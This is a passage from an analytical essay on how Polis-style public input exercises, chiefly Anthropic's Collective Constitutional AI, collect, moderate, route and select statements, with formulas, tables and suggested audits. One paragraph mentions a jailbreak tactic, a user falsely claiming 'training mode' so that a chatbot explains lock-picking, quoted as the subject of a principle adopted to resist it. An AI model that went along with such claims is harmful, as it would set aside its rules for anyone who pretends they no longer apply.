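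One of the high-scoring ideas in New York was to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they wouldn't run their engines in port. The mayor's office said its staff might not have made this a priority, partly because it involved both freight and energy, which the office treated separately. The idea is very specific for a short statement. The OECD's respondents, by contrast, favored "Teach to think, not to regurgitate". OECD staff liked that it was so different from their own language, but a minister who agreed with it would still have to work out what to change in schools.

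Gelauff's scores and Salganik and Levy's measure different things, so their results may not conflict, even though participants' statements drew more agreement than the organizers' in the first study and scored lower in the second. On All Our Ideas, a score is the estimated chance that an idea will beat another idea chosen at random, so a statement that everyone likes a little can lose to one that people really want. New York's officials had also seeded their survey with practical proposals from earlier outreach, while Polis organizers often seed statements that they expect to divide people.

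CCAI also produced some specific rules. Participants wrote three statements asking for AI to be accessible to people with disabilities, and these became a principle. Neither the seed statements nor Anthropic's constitution mentioned disability. It is hard to imagine anyone voting against the idea, and the principle doesn't say what a chatbot should do for a user who is blind or has dyslexia. But it added a subject the developers had left out, and finding such subjects was one reason for asking the public. Huang and colleagues think the principle may help explain why the public's model had a comparatively large reduction in disability bias.

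The most precise rule favors the response that is not "easily led astray" by tricks, and its examples include a user "claiming training mode or pretending that rules don't count". None of the seed statements resembles it. If a user says that the chatbot is in training mode and should now explain how to pick a lock, a grader can easily see which response complies. Although the rule was specific, it won enough support in both opinion groups to enter the constitution.

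### What makes participants write in general terms

Some participants write specific statements, and people who have studied these exercises suggest several reasons why others don't. The strength of the evidence varies widely from one reason to another.

The 140-character limit may rule out statements with several exceptions, because exceptions and conditions take up space, but it can't explain why so many people stopped after naming a virtue. "Ai should not lie" has 17 characters, which left the participant plenty of room to add detail. The idea of banning fracking in New York's watershed took only 70. Even a rule with a condition can fit, such as "If a user describes symptoms, the AI should list likely causes and say when to see a doctor", which is under 100 characters.

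Polis also doesn't let participants reply to each other. Small and colleagues left out threads on purpose, partly to make it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic. As a result, nobody can answer "The AI should be unbiased" by asking whether that includes being unbiased about the shape of the earth, which might lead the statement's author to add a qualification. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could have produced a more reflective result. But the Uber conversation produced the insurance requirement without threads, so the lack of replies can't be enough to make people write in generalities.

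Participants may also copy what they have just read, which the 30-vote rule would have encouraged. One CCAI seed was that the AI should balance both sides on controversial political issues, and a participant later asked for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". The participant may have imitated the seed, or the organizers may have correctly anticipated a common opinion. Gelauff's figures suggest that participants did not copy the seeds closely, because their statements drew much less disagreement than the seeds did. People might copy the form of a seed, such as "The AI should", without taking a side as the seed does.

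People may write more vaguely when they can track how much support their writing gets. The *Agora* study is the closest thing to an experiment on this. Its researchers interviewed 90 people about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favor domestic job applicants over foreign ones, then asked 44 university students to write policies on both topics. Each time a student revised a policy, a language model estimated how strongly each interviewee would support it, and the student saw the results. Students whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus. The study also tested whether hearing people's reasons helps, so some students could listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their views, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

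Both groups raised predicted support from around 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. One student who saw only the scores described trying to sound neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Even a student who could hear the interviews concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". The statements from students who heard the interviews were much better at acknowledging other points of view, but they weren't significantly more specific. Specificity was scored from 0 to 3, where 1 means a general direction and 2 means that the policy specifies at least one detail, such as an hourly wage. Students who heard the interviews averaged 1.68, compared with 1.57 for the other group.

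The interviews show that some people will make a policy vaguer when they are rewarded for making it popular. The experiment can't show how much the visible scores contributed, because both groups saw them. The support was a language model's prediction, not a vote, and vague wording may have raised that prediction more than it would have raised the interviewees' actual support.

It is also unclear how far this applies to Polis, where participants get no score for a draft and usually no prize for a popular statement. Organizers can show participants a display of the opinion groups or of statements with broad support, and participants could use it to learn what kind of statement does well. In 2021, Small and colleagues said that no study had examined how the display affects behavior. An organizer could find out by showing it to half the participants and comparing what the two halves write.

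Participants' knowledge of the subject best fits the examples. The New Yorkers were writing about their own city, and Uber's drivers and passengers knew what could go wrong on a ride. Whoever wrote about "training mode" had probably seen someone try to trick a chatbot, or at least read about it. Most CCAI participants had less knowledge of the subject to draw on.

*Agora* offers some experimental support for this too. Students in both groups wrote more specific policies on the minimum wage than on hiring, and several said they knew less about hiring. Among students who could hear the interviews, specificity averaged 67.9 for the minimum wage and 44.0 for hiring, on a scale from 0 to 100. But a minimum wage policy almost has to include a number, and every student wrote about the minimum wage first, so some may have been tired by the time they reached hiring. A cleaner test would keep the topic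 the same and change only what people know about it. In an exercise like CCAI, organizers could show half the participants a few conversations in which a chatbot had to make a difficult choice, then check whether that half wrote more rules like the one about tricks.

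## Moderating statements and deciding which ones people see

After a participant submits a statement, a moderator decides whether others may vote on it, and the rule for routing statements to voters influences how many people see it. Either step could make the statements voters see more agreeable than the ones participants submitted.

### What moderators accept and reject

Moderators can approve a statement, reject it or leave it undecided. Under permissive moderation, undecided statements can be shown to anyone. Strict moderation, the default according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, hides them from everyone, so moderators who fall behind are in effect rejecting the statements they haven't reached.

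Participants submitted more than 37,000 statements in the 112 conversations for which Gelauff breaks down moderators' decisions. Moderators rejected 45 percent, approved 38 percent and made no decision on the rest. A few large conversations dominate these totals. The median rejection rate was only 14 percent in conversations where participants could get through most of the statements, and 30 percent where the number of statements kept growing. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) reports that moderators rejected 289 of 896 statements in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and 294 of 752 in a set of conversations in New Zealand.

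Most moderation rules exist to save voters' time. The Computational Democracy Project recommends rejecting spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea. It advises moderators to split statements of the last kind and post the parts separately, because otherwise nobody can tell which idea a voter agreed with. But a rule about priorities needs two ideas. If a moderator split "The AI should help users unless they ask for something illegal," the result would be one statement in favor of helpfulness and another in favor of obeying the law. The split would remove the word "unless", which a grader would need to decide what to do when the two conflict.

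Some organizers have rules that favor statements about values. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* lists factual claims that can't easily be verified as one ground for rejection, and asks participants to write from their values and experiences. This keeps out rumors, but it may also keep out a participant's description of a particular problem if it is written as a fact.

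None of these rules requires moderators to remove unpopular opinions. In *Extremism*, the Computational Democracy Project advises them to keep opinions that look extreme unless they are abusive or hateful, because votes will show how extreme those opinions are. But Small and colleagues acknowledge that even light moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on benevolent moderators to avoid it.

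### How CCAI's pool shrank to 275 statements

CCAI's moderators set their criteria in advance, drawing on existing guidance for Polis. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They reworded statements where they could, but the pool still fell from 1,127 submissions to 275 statements.

That is much more than in a typical Polis conversation, though asking every recruit to contribute probably brought in more nonsense and repetition. Huang and colleagues describe the criteria with examples but don't break down the roughly 850 removals by reason. That breakdown matters because some criteria could have opposite effects on the pool.

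The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant. Huang and colleagues explain that the model couldn't report anything, and that changing its constitution wouldn't give it that ability. This was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2023, but the statement was also unusually concrete. It concerns a recognizable situation, in which a user reveals a crime, and calls for an action that many people would oppose on privacy grounds. Moderators could have kept the issue in the exercise by rewording the statement as "The AI should urge users to report crimes they know about," which a grader could apply to a pair of responses.

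A scope rule is likely to remove concrete demands more often than general ones. Developers can train almost any chatbot to sound respectful, so a request for respect is almost always in scope. But meeting a request for a particular action may require a tool, a source of data or a decision by the company. The scope also changes with the technology, since a model that can send email could report a crime. One example doesn't show how often this happened in CCAI, but someone could count the cases in the published submissions.

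Removing duplicates should reduce the share of generalities in the pool. Most exact repeats are probably generalities, because far more people will independently write that an AI should be honest than will write a rule about users who claim to be in training mode. CCAI's moderators left some of these repeats in the pool, and the team merged them after the vote.

The effect also depends on what counts as a duplicate. The Computational Democracy Project suggests that if "We need better traffic management" is already in the pool, moderators should reject "Traffic management has been really bad," but keep both statements if the difference in meaning matters. A hurried moderator might miss such a difference. If "The AI should be honest" arrived early, the moderator could reject the more useful "The AI should say when it has guessed a date" as a duplicate.

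Rewording is harder to trace because organizers post the new version as their own statement. Gelauff looked for it by comparing statements that organizers added during voting with participants' earlier statements, and then with an equal number of later ones, which the organizers couldn't have copied. The rate of close matches was 9.8 percent with earlier statements and 0.2 percent with later ones, a difference of about 40 times. Some matches could be coincidences, but the pattern suggests that organizers reword what participants write. A researcher could compare the matched pairs to see whether the new versions are vaguer.

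### Whether moderators remove dissent or confusion

Gelauff's comparison of 1,212 rejected statements with others in the same conversations, matched for number of votes, gives some idea of what moderators remove.

| Type of vote | Difference for rejected statements | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 9.3 points lower | 4.4 to 14.1 points lower |
| Pass | 6.7 points higher | 3.8 to 9.8 points higher |
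| Disagree | 2.6 points higher | 1.0 point lower to 6.4 points higher |

Only the rise in passes was statistically significant, so moderators seem mostly to have followed the guidance and removed statements that voters found unclear or irrelevant. If they had mainly been removing dissent, disagreement should have risen the most.

People may also pass on a clear statement because they don't know the subject, and the button in CCAI was labeled "Pass / Unsure". The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language. If a nurse wrote a precise rule about when a chatbot should give the dose of a drug, most voters might pass on it. Removing that statement would make the pool less confusing but also less specific.

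Moderators may also have removed more dissent than the average shows. Rejected duplicates should draw about as much disagreement as the statements they repeat. If half of the 1,212 statements were duplicates, the other half would have drawn about 5 points more disagreement than comparable statements, rather than the average of 2.6.

The larger gap in the test is still the statements rejected before anyone voted, because a moderator who wanted to keep an opinion out would probably reject it on arrival. The 1,212 statements in the test are a small and unusual fraction of the nearly 17,000 rejected across the 112 conversations. Moderators had either approved them at first or not yet reached them when people voted. The test is therefore good evidence only about statements that moderators withdrew.

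### How the routing formula works

Participants can't choose which statement to vote on next. This hardly matters when the pool of statements is small, because the median participant in those conversations voted on 93 percent of the available statements and routing mostly changed the order. It matters much more when the pool is large, as in CCAI, where a typical participant never saw most of the statements.

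Gelauff reconstructed the routing formula from Polis's source code. Each statement has a priority:

priority = [(1 − *p*) × *a* × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes on the statement, *a* is the estimated share who agree, *p* is the estimated share who pass, and *E* is a measure called extremity. If *A* people have agreed and *P* have passed, *a* = (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2) and *p* = (*P* + 1)/(*S* + 2), so both estimates start at one half. A statement with twice the priority of another is twice as likely to be the next one a participant sees.

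The last term in the brackets helps new statements. It equals 9 before anyone has voted, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen, and then approaches 1. Without it, a statement submitted late would have little chance of catching up.

The agreement term, *a*, favors statements that people agree with. After ten votes, it is 11/12 if everyone agreed and 1/12 if everyone disagreed, a ratio of 11 to 1. Because the formula squares the whole product, the first statement is 121 times as likely to appear next as the second if both have the same extremity. After thirty votes each, the ratio is 31 to 1 before squaring and 961 to 1 afterward.

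Passes lower a statement's priority in two ways. They reduce 1 − *p*, and they reduce *a* because each pass adds to the total votes but not to the agreements. The formula gives these weights after ten votes, again with extremity held equal.

| Votes on the statement | Priority compared with ten agreements |
|---|---|
| 10 agree | 1 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | about 1/3 |
| 5 agree, 5 pass | about 1/11 |
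| 10 disagree | 1/121 |
| 10 pass | 1/14,641 |

The first few votes can therefore have lasting effects. If the first three voters pass on a statement, its priority falls to about one-eightieth of what it was before anyone voted. Gelauff warns that other participants may then rarely see it, which leaves few chances for its priority to recover. This could easily happen to the nurse's rule about doses, while voters would agree with "The AI should be honest" at once.

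Extremity has the opposite effect, because it raises the priority of statements that separate the opinion groups. Suppose 24 of 30 voters agree with one statement, 15 of 30 agree with another, and the rest disagree. If both statements have the same extremity, the first is about 2.4 times as likely to appear. The second becomes equally likely to appear if its value of 1 + *E* is a little more than one and a half times the first's.

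Extremity measures how well a statement predicts where people fall on the opinion map, according to a member of the Polis team who answered a question from phoqui in *Divisiveness/consensus metric in automatic report*. Some statements draw many votes on both sides and still have low extremity, because the division doesn't match the map's main axes. In the vTaiwan conversation, for example, a proposal about tipping might have split both the supporters and the opponents of Uber evenly. It would have had only average agreement, and its extremity would have done little to raise its chance of being shown. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* describes divisive statements as more likely to appear, which is accurate only if they divide people along the main axes. Any admitted statement can still appear at any time.

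It is less certain how much this affects the final selection. Group-aware consensus depends on the rate of agreement, so a platitude doesn't score higher just because more people saw it. But a rarely shown statement has a less reliable score, and the software pulls that score toward one half. Routing may also influence what people write, since it determines most of the examples they read first.

An organizer could instead choose which statements people see with the aim of selecting a representative set. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) proposes algorithms that do this even though each person votes on only some of the statements. Participants' views would determine which statements belong in the set, and a statement wouldn't need to appeal to every group. The paper suggests a deadline for submissions because its guarantee of representation doesn't cover late statements that too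 few people can vote on. Some Polis conversations have already had such a deadline.

### The routing error of 2025–2026

Polis gave every statement the same priority until January 2018, and a software bug made priorities uniform again between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment. Because nobody introduced it to suit a particular topic or group of participants, it offers a way to separate the effect of routing from other reasons why people agree.

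A researcher would first have to find out which conversations the fault affected. Dates alone aren't enough, because DEMDIS, for example, has a separate copy of the code and may never have installed the faulty version. The votes would provide a check, because under the normal formula a statement that the first voters passed on should soon stop collecting votes, while under uniform routing it should collect them as quickly as the others.

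The simplest test is whether seed statements and participants' statements drew more similar levels of disagreement under uniform routing than under the normal formula. The normal formula may widen the gap by giving popular statements more votes and keeping unpopular ones below the seven votes Gelauff required.

Researchers could also use the bug to test whether routing changes what people write. Participants in the affected conversations read a more mixed sample of statements before writing their own. Researchers could weight every statement equally, regardless of its vote count, and check whether statements written in that period drew more disagreement than those from other years. If they did, reading popular statements probably encourages people to write similar ones. If only the number of votes per statement changed, routing would affect which statements people see but not what they write.

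The comparison would be most convincing if it were limited to organizers who ran similar conversations before and during the period, since topics and participants also affect agreement. It would still measure only popularity, so to learn whether routing makes statements vaguer, the researcher would need people to rate how vague the statements are without seeing the votes.

### Agreeing whatever the statement

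Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1999 estimate by Krosnick that the effect in humans is around 10 percent. One possible explanation is that people don't like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. That reluctance may be weaker in Polis, where other participants write most of the statements, but Polis uses the same agree/disagree format.

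Hill and Roberts randomly assigned people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions and found that acquiescence could raise the estimated share of people holding some conspiracy beliefs by more than half. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* later traced part of the pattern in their data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and found that attention checks alone didn't solve the problem. This is a concern for any exercise that recruits through a survey company, as CCAI did. Someone clicking "agree" to get through the 30 votes required before writing a statement would add support to every statement they voted on.

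Political scientists often overlook acquiescence in their own surveys, according to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, so organizers of Polis conversations may well overlook it too. In Gelauff's data, the median participant agreed with 61.5 percent of the statements they voted on and disagreed with 17.3 percent. At least a tenth of participants agreed with every statement they voted on. Some of them cast only one or two votes, and others may have sincerely agreed, so these figures can't show how much of the agreement came from acquiescence.

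If acquiescence adds ten percentage points, a statement that 75 percent of people really support would get about 85 percent. This makes broad agreement less impressive, but it can't by itself explain why generalities rank above specific proposals, because adding the same amount to every statement leaves the ranking unchanged. Acquiescence would favor generalities only if people were more likely to agree automatically with them than with specific statements. They may be, since a hurried voter would find little to object to in a statement like "The AI should be good oriented."

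CCAI's published votes allow a rough check on whether participants agreed too readily. Anyone who agreed with both of the opposed seed statements on liberty and the common good either did so too readily or interpreted them in a way that removed the conflict. If many people agreed with both, that would be a reason to distrust the agreement on easier statements as well.

A better check would show a random half of participants a statement and the other half its opposite. If 80 percent agreed that the AI should give medical advice and 40 percent agreed that it should not, some of that agreement could not reflect settled opinions. Facilitators might resist filling the pool with such pairs. *Polis Discussion*, a set of Japanese notes on the platform's online forum, records a disagreement over whether opposing statements are usually unnecessary or the pool should include both sides, partly because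 a group is easier to understand from what it supports than from what it rejects. An organizer could avoid much of the extra work by pairing only a few statements.

### Auditing the moderators

An outside judge can use Polis's standard data export to see which statements moderators rejected, but the export does not include the moderators' reasons or the times of their decisions.

It can be hard to tell why a moderator rejected a statement from the statement and the guidelines alone. Bhatia and Sukthankar asked Mixtral, an older language model, to apply the Polis guidelines to five sets of statements and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators. The best version averaged an F1 score of 0.24, where 1 means the model rejected exactly the same statements as the humans and 0 means none of its rejections matched theirs. The model read each statement separately, so it couldn't reliably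 recognize duplicates, and newer models would probably do better.

Organizers could have moderators choose and log a reason each time they reject a statement. The log should include the statement that a duplicate supposedly repeats, and both versions of any statement that was reworded. A reviewer could then check whether moderators were using "irrelevant" to reject difficult requests, or had kept a general statement and discarded a more detailed one.

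The rejected statements should be public too. The Computational Democracy Project recommends releasing the full export, and CCAI published its data from before and after processing. Organizers may have to withhold statements that are abusive or contain private information, but they can still report how many they withheld. Publication would also help authors, because Polis doesn't tell them when their statements are rejected. The Crowd Wisdom Project lets participants appeal when moderators remove their statements, but they can't appeal unless they notice that a statement is missing.

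Putting a random sample of rejected statements to a vote would fill the main gap in Gelauff's test. The sample should include statements that moderators rejected on arrival and leave out only nonsense, abuse and private information. Polis doesn't let moderators restore a rejected statement, but they can copy its text into a new seed. Each sampled statement should have the same chance of appearing, because the normal formula would soon hide those that participants passed on. In an exercise the size of CCAI, getting 50 votes on each of 60 statements would take about three extra votes per participant. Organizers should decide beforehand whether a sampled statement that wins broad support can enter the final list.

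If participants voted on a sample of rejected statements and disagreed with them much more often than with the admitted ones, moderators had probably been removing dissent. More passes would suggest that the rejected statements were confusing or covered unfamiliar subjects. The votes wouldn't measure whether the rejected statements were more specific, so a few readers would need to rate both rejected and admitted statements without knowing which were which. In Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI), they could start with the statements removed as irrelevant, which are the most likely to include concrete demands such as reporting crimes.

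## Selecting statements by agreement across groups

When voting ends, the organizers need a rule for deciding which statements to keep. Polis's rule depends on the opinion groups, so a statement's score can change if the software divides the same participants differently.

### How the software finds opinion groups

The software places people who voted alike close together on a map. It first drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a threshold that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. It then fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people who cast few votes toward the middle. To correct for this, it moves each person outward by a factor of √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 34 of CCAI's 275 statements, the factor is about 2.8.

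A method called k-means then divides the participants on the map into groups. It places a chosen number of center points on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups with distance between them.

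In *Opinion Groups*, the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that there is no single right way to find such groups. It describes k-means as an old, simple method that finds only a limited range of patterns but gives predictable, easily interpreted results.

The software always sorts participants into at least two groups, however they vote. If they agree about nearly everything, it separates them by the few statements on which they differ. In Anthropic's announcement, Huang and colleagues report that CCAI's participants split into two groups but broadly agreed about most statements in the pool. The two groups are therefore not evidence that the participants belonged to opposed camps, and agreement between the groups may have been easy to reach.

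### Calculating group-aware consensus

Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

GAC = the product, over all groups, of (*A* + 1)/(*V* + 2)

Here *A* is the number of people in a group who agreed with the statement and *V* is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and keep the first one or two votes from producing a score near 0 or 1.

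CCAI had two groups, and its cut-off turned out to be a GAC of 0.723. This table gives approximate scores for statements with many votes.

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | GAC | Above CCAI's cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 0.85 | Yes |
| 100% | 73% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 85% | 85% | 0.72 | Borderline |
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| 75% | 75% | 0.56 | No |
| 98% | 20% | 0.20 | No |

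If group A has nine times as many members as group B, about 90 percent of all participants agree with the statement in the last row, but it scores far below the one that 80 percent of each group supports. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the formula is meant to let even one small, united group keep a statement from scoring well.

A given GAC score is harder to reach when there are more groups, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1. If support is equal across groups, a GAC of 0.723 requires about 85 percent agreement in each group when there are two groups, 90 percent when there are three and 94 percent when there are five. An organizer who used CCAI's cut-off in a conversation with five groups would therefore set a much stricter standard.

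Passes also count against a statement. If 75 percent of each group agree, 20 percent pass and 5 percent disagree, the GAC is about 0.56. If 92 percent of each group agree and 8 percent disagree, it is about 0.85, even though more people disagree. Excluding passes from the calculation would reverse the order, with the first statement scoring about 0.88 and the second still about 0.85.

Counting passes makes sense because a statement that most people passed on hardly has broad support. But it also means that a precise rule people don't feel able to judge, like the nurse's rule about doses, may score lower than a platitude. Huang and colleagues did not analyze which statements people tended to pass on, but they published the votes, so a researcher could recalculate the scores without passes and see whether more specific statements would have been selected.

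The added 1 and 2 matter only when a statement has few votes. With two groups, a statement that everyone agrees with needs five votes in each group to reach 0.723, because four in each give only (5/6)², or 0.69. A statement with 90 percent support in each group fails with ten votes per group but passes with twenty. CCAI's statements received up to about 140 votes each on average, enough to make the adjustment small. The adjustment would mainly have hurt statements that arrived late or that the routing rule seldom showed.

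### Where CCAI's cut-off came from

The CCAI team set its cut-off for consensus by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. It counted 95 separate ideas there, then went down the ranking of public statements until it had 95 different ideas from those too, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Two people independently split the statements into ideas and then resolved their disagreements.

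Huang and colleagues explain that they hadn't changed their training method and thought it was more likely to work with a constitution similar to Anthropic's in length and density. They could have chosen another threshold, matched the number of principles instead of ideas, or kept every statement and given higher-scoring ones more weight in training. They acknowledge that no particular threshold was the true one.

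As a result, the agreement a statement needed depended on the length of the developer's own document. If Anthropic's constitution had contained only 60 ideas, the public's rules would have needed more support to be included. But counting only different ideas helped, because the many statements about honesty didn't take places from statements on other subjects.

GAC across the pool ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. If support were equal in both groups, the mean would correspond to 80 percent agreement in each and the median to about 84 percent. The cut-off was a little above the median, so somewhat less than half the pool met it.

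These figures suggest that the bridging filter was not the main source of the agreement. If the team had drawn statements from the pool at random, about half would still have had a GAC of 0.70 or more. The question, participants, seeds and moderators had already produced a pool with little disagreement. The filter could still have changed the constitution by removing the minority of statements that dealt with hard choices.

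### How much the grouping matters

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticize Polis for judging every statement by a single division of the participants into groups. Remesh, another platform for collecting opinions, also uses only one division. It usually starts with groups that the organizers have named, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its support in the group that supports it least.

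To test the effect, Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to surveys from two French presidential elections in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. In the 2007 data, 47 percent of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and his supporters came from across the political spectrum. He came first on both alternative scores that Blair and colleagues propose, but GAC ranked him 11th out of 12 because of where the software drew the groups.

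They also deleted some of the votes and checked how well each method could reproduce its original ranking. GAC became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half the votes remained. When they deleted votes in a way that imitated Polis's routing, GAC's ranking tended to run opposite to the original when few votes remained. In the Polis conversations they looked up, participants had typically cast only 15.5 percent of the possible votes. The figure for CCAI was about 12 percent.

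The French data probably exaggerate the danger for CCAI, though. With 15 percent of the votes left, a typical voter in 2007 would have rated about two of the 12 candidates. Polis's method drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, so it would have had almost nobody left to group. CCAI's participants saw a similarly small share of the pool, but they cast an average of 34 votes each, which gives the software much more information about each person than two votes would.

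An unstable grouping also doesn't necessarily favor platitudes. Blair and colleagues applied GAC to a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, and the top-ranked statement was a worry that customers would face higher prices and start going out less. Only 59 percent of voters agreed with this prediction, and many rejected it. One of the alternative scores favored a more general statement, that something had to be done about income inequality and that the policy was a good if imperfect start. These results come from a single conversation.

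CCAI's data are public, so anyone could divide the participants into three or four groups and see which statements still made the top 95 ideas. The highest-scoring statements would probably remain however the participants were divided, because nearly everyone in both original groups agreed with them. Statements near the cut-off could easily change places with others that just missed it.

### What happened to the seeds

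The team tagged eight of the 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, so the seeds provide a rough test of what the filter removed. Readers can trace which seeds became principles by comparing their wording with the 75 principles listed in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

| Team's tag | In the constitution | Not in the constitution |
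|---|---|---|
| Not controversial (13) | Helpfulness; racism and sexism; threats and aggression; harm; human equality; human rights; torture, slavery and cruelty; threats to humanity; confidence in information | Balance on political issues; professional advice; human-like identity; obedience |
| Potentially controversial (8) | None clearly | Conspiracy theories (doubtful); non-Western perspectives; marginalized communities; historical injustices; free speech; common good; individual liberty; democracy |

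Nine of the 13 uncontroversial seeds became principles or parts of principles. Six appear word for word in Huang and colleagues' table of the statements they merged, and the other three became principles with almost the same wording.

The seed statement against endorsing conspiracy theories is the doubtful case. One principle favors the response that "least expands on conspiracy theories or violence" and also mentions misinformation. The seed mentioned neither violence nor misinformation, and the team tried to change wording as little as possible, so this principle more likely came from a participant's statement.

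If the tag had made no difference, the chance that all nine successful seeds would come from the 13 uncontroversial ones would have been about 1 in 400. The organizers were evidently good at predicting what would divide people, and the filter worked as intended. Huang and colleagues don't say why the failed seeds are missing, except for those on liberty and the common good, but the rest presumably missed the cut-off too.

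Some of the controversial seeds were vague too, such as the statement that the AI should act in support of democracy. The filter removes statements that people dispute or pass on, whether or not they are precise. This does not show whether it also keeps ambiguous statements more often than precise ones.

The common good is a clearer example of what was lost. The seed statement that ranked it above individual preferences or rights failed, but a participant's statement that the AI should "encourage the common good between humans" became part of a principle. Similarly, the constitution favors respect for human autonomy but omits the seed statement that ranked individual liberty above collective welfare. This match is looser because the autonomy statement was mainly about AI controlling people. In both cases, though, people could support the value when they didn't have to give up something else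 for it.

Seeds about chatbots also did badly. The team tagged four of the 13 uncontroversial seeds as specific to language models, and only one of them, about confidence in information, was included, compared with eight of the other nine. Most of those eight would suit any decent person or institution, while the failed seeds on professional advice and obedience would have restricted what a chatbot does when a user asks for a diagnosis or gives it an order. Critics would expect this pattern, although the numbers are small and many participants may have had a good reason to vote against these seeds, such as wanting medical advice from a chatbot.

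The filter also favored the developer's own ideas. Five of the nine successful seeds came from Anthropic's constitution, which had supplied only seven of the 21. The team had written most of the controversial seeds itself to broaden the range of views, and participants' votes removed these seeds.

### Whether low polarization shows common ground

Huang and colleagues see the agreement in CCAI as one of its main results. The median polarization index was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 means a unanimous vote. Multiplying the index by the share of votes that weren't passes gave a median of 0.23. They argue that participants of different ages, incomes and regions largely wanted the same behavior from a chatbot. This could give AI developers common ground to build on and make it less likely that some part of the public will reject the rules for ignoring its views.

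Other exercises on AI have found similar agreement. *Recursive Public* reports on a project in which more than 1,000 people discussed how to govern AI. It found "firm consensus" (70 percent or more) on 307 of 389 statements, but significant divisions on certain questions.

Some of the agreement in CCAI seems substantive. Three participants wrote that an AI should identify itself as an AI, and the merged version of their statements became a principle. Under this principle, a chatbot should say no if a lonely user asks whether it is a real person, even if the user would prefer another answer. A company that sells artificial companions might well object. It is useful for a developer to know that people in both opinion groups supported this rule.

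The index can't show how much of the agreement was of this kind, because its value depends on the statements as well as the participants. Participants who agreed on torture and honesty had different views on marginalized communities and free speech. If the pool had contained 100 more statements like the eight controversial seeds, the median index would almost certainly have been higher, even if no participant had changed their mind. A low index could mean that the public agrees about how chatbots should behave, or that the pool contained little to disagree about.

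Support in CCAI was also high for a Polis conversation. The average GAC corresponds to about 80 percent agreement in each group, while the median participant in the conversations Gelauff studied agreed with 61.5 percent of the statements they voted on. People may agree more about chatbots than about other subjects, but the broad question and participants who clicked "agree" automatically may also have raised the figure.

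We can also learn little about partisan divides from the results. The team suggests that public participation could transcend them, but it balanced its sample by age, gender, income and geography, and did not break down the votes by any demographic characteristic. It formed the opinion groups from the votes alone. The two groups might have followed party lines if Democrats and Republicans had disagreed about a few statements and agreed about the rest, but the published analysis doesn't show whether the groups split that way.

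Blair and colleagues propose a different score, called pairwise disagreement, that could at least show when there was little disagreement to bridge. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it finds the share of all statements on which they differ, then adds up these shares. A statement scores well if many people approve of it and those people disagree about other statements.

If everyone agreed with 99 of 100 statements and split evenly on the last, Polis would form two groups from the last statement and give each of the other 99 a GAC of almost 1. Their pairwise disagreement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.01, because their supporters differ on just one statement in 100. An organizer who saw both scores would know that the agreement hadn't bridged much, but couldn't tell whether the public was united or the statements were bland.

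It also wouldn't remove the platitudes, because under pairwise disagreement, as under GAC, no statement can beat one that everybody approves of. Blair and colleagues say that their scores deliberately ignore what a statement means. They suggest having people or a language model rate how substantial each statement is, so that platitudes would count for less when the method looks for divisions among participants. This would change what counts as a disagreement worth bridging, but a platitude could still win unless the organizers also used the ratings to choose the final list.

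To find out whether the public agrees or the statements are just bland, organizers have to put different statements to the same people. Prothro and Grigg did this when they asked the same voters about free speech in general and about a speech against religion. CCAI's organizers could have asked participants about two or three cases in which following each winning principle would have drawbacks. For the principle on impartiality, they might have asked whether a chatbot should give the case against vaccines when a parent asks if vaccines are safe. If most people in both groups still chose the same answers, the groups would have real common ground.

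### Whether this is consensus

Some organizers don't think high scores are enough to call a result "consensus". *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, led by Rogier de la Rive Box, that tried Polis once and decided not to use it again. The software had identified consensus among statements that, to the organizers, had "no substantive connections". De la Rive Box believes that people can reach consensus only by discussing something in person, and his association began building its own alternative.

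Connor, an anthropologist, argues that Polis's developers have changed the meaning of "consensus" from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds in votes. She calls the results "illusions of consensus", partly because they leave out the relationships and conflicts in which people form their opinions. Her study relies mainly on the developers' public statements and on media coverage. She found no other public criticism quite like de la Rive Box's, and one organizer's disappointment isn't enough to establish how common the problem is.

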